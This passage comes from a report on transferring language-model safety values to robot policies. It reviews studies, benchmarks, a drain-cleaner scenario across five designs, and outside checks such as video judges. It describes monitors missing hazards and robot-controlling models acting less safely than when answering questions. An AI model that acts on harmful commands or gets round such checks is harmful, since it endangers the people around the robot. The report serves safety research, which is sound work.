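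U_base / S_base − U_chat / S_chat

Dividing by S prevents a clumsier robot from looking safer just because it is clumsy. A result near zero would mean that the chat training had not affected how the robot moves its arms.

### When a policy represents an instruction without following it

Even a value that survives robot training may not influence movement. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, the choice of object, in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

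In simulation, the four policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two VLAs also usually went for the old object, π0.5 80.8% of the time and GR00T N1.7 94.2%. Yet linear probes on these VLAs could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly.

The probes read the features of the instruction's words, which included the object's name, so their success is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers also estimated that, on real robots, the instruction accounted for only 9.7% of the inputs' total contribution to the actions in π0.5 and 13.5% in GR00T N1.7. Most of the rest came from the images and the robot's own state. Fine-tuning had also changed the features so that they varied more with the scene and less with the requested object. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that either effect caused the failures.

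The study didn't test harmful instructions, but it gives a reason to interpret probes cautiously. If a policy can represent "BBQ sauce" and still pick up the tomato sauce, it can also represent "poison" and still pour it. Finding the concept of harm inside a VLA therefore doesn't show that the concept prevents harmful actions.

Policies do use instructions when their training makes the words necessary. In LIBERO-Goal, one scene serves several tasks, so a policy can't identify the task from the image alone. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Karne and Balaji also took their kitchen tasks from LIBERO-Goal, so their π0.5 was probably using the instruction to identify the task. But it had never learned that a task's purpose could be a reason to stop. Better instruction following won't fix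 this, and it would make a robot more reliable at carrying out harmful requests, such as one to pour drain cleaner.

### Judging a scene and acting safely in it

Much of the evidence on semantic safety comes from tests in which no robot moves. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise dangers in text, images and video. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and also tested "constitutions", which are rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. Automatic revisions raised one constitution's benchmark score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Constitutions suit a model that reads long prompts, but a single extra sentence in the prompt stopped OpenVLA-OFT from working.

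The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on hospital injury reports. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% when they had to judge how an action would change the risk. Accuracy at recognising dangers was also lower in video than in text, by about 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

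The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits. Given a picture and a rule, such as a maximum weight per arm, they had to point to objects the robot could handle. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which matters because a robot often has to run a small model. Safety training helped here too. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model on only 200 extra examples that included written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, and it broke the rules less often than any other model they tested.

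Those scores date from September 2025, and newer models do better. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and noticing nearby people. But a good score shows only that a model can spot the danger when a question draws attention to it. When the instruction is just to pour, the robot's software has to check for the danger without being prompted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models were much less safe when controlling a simulated robot than when answering questions, which suggests that the difference between prompted and unprompted checks is large.

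*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses to have a VLA do something unsafe and whether it asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

### One instruction, five designs

Suppose a bottle of drain cleaner and a water jug stand on a kitchen counter, and someone tells a robot to "pour the drain cleaner into the water jug". The places where a value could stop the robot differ from design to design:

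| Design | Where a value could intervene | Language-model methods that transfer | Robot-specific work |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | Backbone, especially if it writes subtasks | Refusal training, written reasoning | Demonstrations of refusal |
| World action model | Text encoder, predicted video | Screening the prompt, judging the video | Accurate video, fast checks |
| Latent planner | Choice of goal, cost | Screening the request, labelling examples of harm | A harm term in the cost |
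| Simulation-trained controller | Reward, choice of task | Help with writing and reviewing rewards | Simulated hazards, sensors that can detect them |
| General reasoning model | Refusal before it acts | Nearly all of them | Safety training on robot control, monitoring of the result |

In a VLA, the instruction goes straight into the backbone. If the model writes a subtask first, as π0.5 can, it could write a refusal instead, and developers could train it to do so with ordinary language-model methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that writes out its reasoning between actions, which gives its trained values more chances to affect what it does. A written refusal must still stop the action expert, which otherwise produces a movement regardless of the text. A VLA that outputs only actions has to refuse by holding still or backing away, so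 it needs demonstrations like those in HazardArena.

Developers could also try preference training, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that this is harder with robots than with text because comparing two movements means running both, and one of them may be dangerous.

In a world action model such as DreamZero, a text encoder represents the meaning of the instruction but cannot answer it. Video developers do some safety work of their own; Google, for example, filtered unsafe content out of the data for its Veo generator. But such a filter would probably keep a clip of someone pouring liquid into a jug, because it looks harmless.

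The predicted video gives a second chance to stop the robot, provided that the judge checking it for hazards also sees the instruction. When Chen and colleagues used the VLM Qwen3-VL to detect hazards, it caught 83% of them from pictures and instructions but only 24% from pictures alone. FastWAM doesn't generate video on the robot, so this check isn't possible.

A latent planner like V-JEPA 2-AC receives a goal picture instead of the sentence, and a jug of drain cleaner may look exactly like a jug of water. A developer could add a penalty for harm to the planner's cost,

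D′ = D + βH

where D is the distance to the goal, H an estimate of harm between 0 and 1, and β its weight. Suppose that doing nothing leaves a distance of 1.0 and no harm, while pouring leaves a distance of 0.2. The planner will pour unless βH is more than 0.8. With β = 1, a harm estimate of 0.9 stops it and an estimate of 0.7 doesn't. Raising β to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.4, but the robot may then also refuse to pour hot tea.

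A language model could help label the examples used to train the harm estimate, but the estimate itself has to work on the planner's predicted features. The search may also find actions whose harm the estimate misses, just as it finds actions whose forecasts are too optimistic.

For a simulation-trained controller, the important decisions come before the robot moves. If a developer rewards a pouring policy only for getting liquid into the jug, the policy will learn to pour any liquid. The reward could include a penalty for pouring from a hazardous container, but the simulator would have to include such containers and the policy would need camera images to distinguish them. A language model could write or review the reward code. With a whole-body controller such as SONIC, whatever directs the controller has to make the decision about the drain cleaner.

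A general reasoning model reads the sentence as a chatbot would, and it can decline in words and send no command. Refusal training therefore transfers most directly to this design, though Bhamidipaty and colleagues' results show that it loses some of its effect. The protection also works only while the model is running. If the model writes a program to fill the jug from whichever bottle is on the left, and that program later runs without the model, it will pour from that bottle even if it contains drain cleaner.

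### Checking a predicted video before the robot moves

Video prediction could reveal dangers that the instruction doesn't mention. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would see if the robot followed a given sequence of poses. They then let a VLA act inside the predicted scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

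They left out requests such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter can reject those from the instruction and the first picture, without running the policy. A filter can reject the drain cleaner request in the same way. Video checks are most useful for requests that sound harmless, where the danger depends on how the robot moves.

The video may also be wrong. In one prediction by Choromanski and colleagues, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. People scored their episodes, which lasted only eight seconds, to test policies before use, but a check on a working robot would have to be automatic and faster. DreamZero predicts 1.6 seconds at a time, and most segments before a pour would show only a gripper closing around a bottle or carrying it.

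A check of this kind works only if the video shows the harm and the judge recognises it:

P(stop) = P(video shows the harm) × P(judge recognises it)

If the first probability were 0.9 and the second were 0.73, the share of chemical hazards that Qwen3-VL caught in HazardArena, the check would stop about 66% of dangerous pours. A world action model's own video may be less reliable than a prediction from a separate model like Veo. DreamZero, for example, generates video and commands in one network, so if it mistakes the drain cleaner for juice, both will contain the error.

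### A careful planner and an unfamiliar motor policy

The most obvious way to bring language-model values to a robot is to place a well-aligned reasoning model above the motor policy, and Google recommends this design for On-Device 2. Hansen and Xu explain that ER 2 can delegate movements to any lower-level VLA. But the reasoning model may lack information about how a particular VLA will respond to its instructions.

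Suppose the planner refuses to use the drain cleaner and tells the VLA to pour juice into the jug instead. Both bottles are within reach, but in the VLA's training data the robot always picked up the bottle on the left, where the drain cleaner now stands. If the VLA behaves like the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, it will probably pour the drain cleaner and poison the water, even though the planner's instruction was safe.

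The planner can monitor the robot and intervene, but it has to detect the mistake in time. ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. It is less reliable at tracking progress through a task, and sorted video frames into five levels of progress with only 57.4% accuracy. It did much better at finding the moment of a key event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be precise enough to stop a cup from overflowing, but pouring the wrong liquid into a jug for even a second can contaminate it.

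The division of labour also hides the purpose of a task from the motor policy. In the hierarchical policies that Kadam and Parsa describe, the motor policy receives a subtask, a path or a goal image from the planner, but never the user's instruction. The movements of π0.5 likewise depend only on its subtask. Even a perfectly aligned motor policy would have no reason to refuse a subtask such as "pick up the bottle on the left". Safety then depends on the planner understanding the whole task and the motor policy doing what the planner asks.

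### Whether to invest in methods that work with any backbone

Since nobody knows which design will prevail, safety researchers could concentrate on methods that don't depend on the backbone. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several that inspect a robot's commands from outside the model. Safety Chip blocks proposed actions that violate rules about what may happen in which order. RoboSafe checks the safety of the proposed action and the robot's recent history. CORE identifies unsafe regions in the camera image and uses them to filter the motor commands. A developer could keep checks like these when replacing a VLA with a world action model.

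Tests and training data can also remain useful after a change of backbone. HazardArena's paired tasks can test any policy able to attempt them, and a world action model could learn from the same demonstrations of refusal, though Chen and colleagues used them only with VLAs. Inherited alignment has so far shown little effect on movement, so a developer who waits for it may end up with no protection.

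The opposing view is that outside checks are cruder than values inside the model. A limit on speed or force doesn't prevent a robot from pouring drain cleaner slowly and carefully. A judge that understands chemicals is itself a VLM and has blind spots. In HazardArena, Qwen3-VL caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also raised false alarms on 13% of harmless chemical tasks. If one chemical request in 1,000 were harmful, a robot with this judge would wrongly stop about 130 times for each harmful request, and its owner might well switch the judge off.

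Rules also cover only the cases their writers anticipated. A backbone that kept a language model's broad knowledge of harm through robot training might handle cases that no rule mentions, but that knowledge may never influence the robot's actions if nobody works on preserving it. This is the best argument for continuing to study the backbone.

For now, the case for outside methods is stronger, because every design needs them and some already reduce unsafe behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* recommends combining semantic, physical and operational safeguards, since no single layer stops every accident. Language-model alignment still matters to these methods, because the planner and the judge are often language models. Research on the backbone should start with the comparison of chat-trained and base VLMs. It needs only two training runs and a set of paired tasks,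 and a clear difference would justify much more work on preserving a backbone's values.
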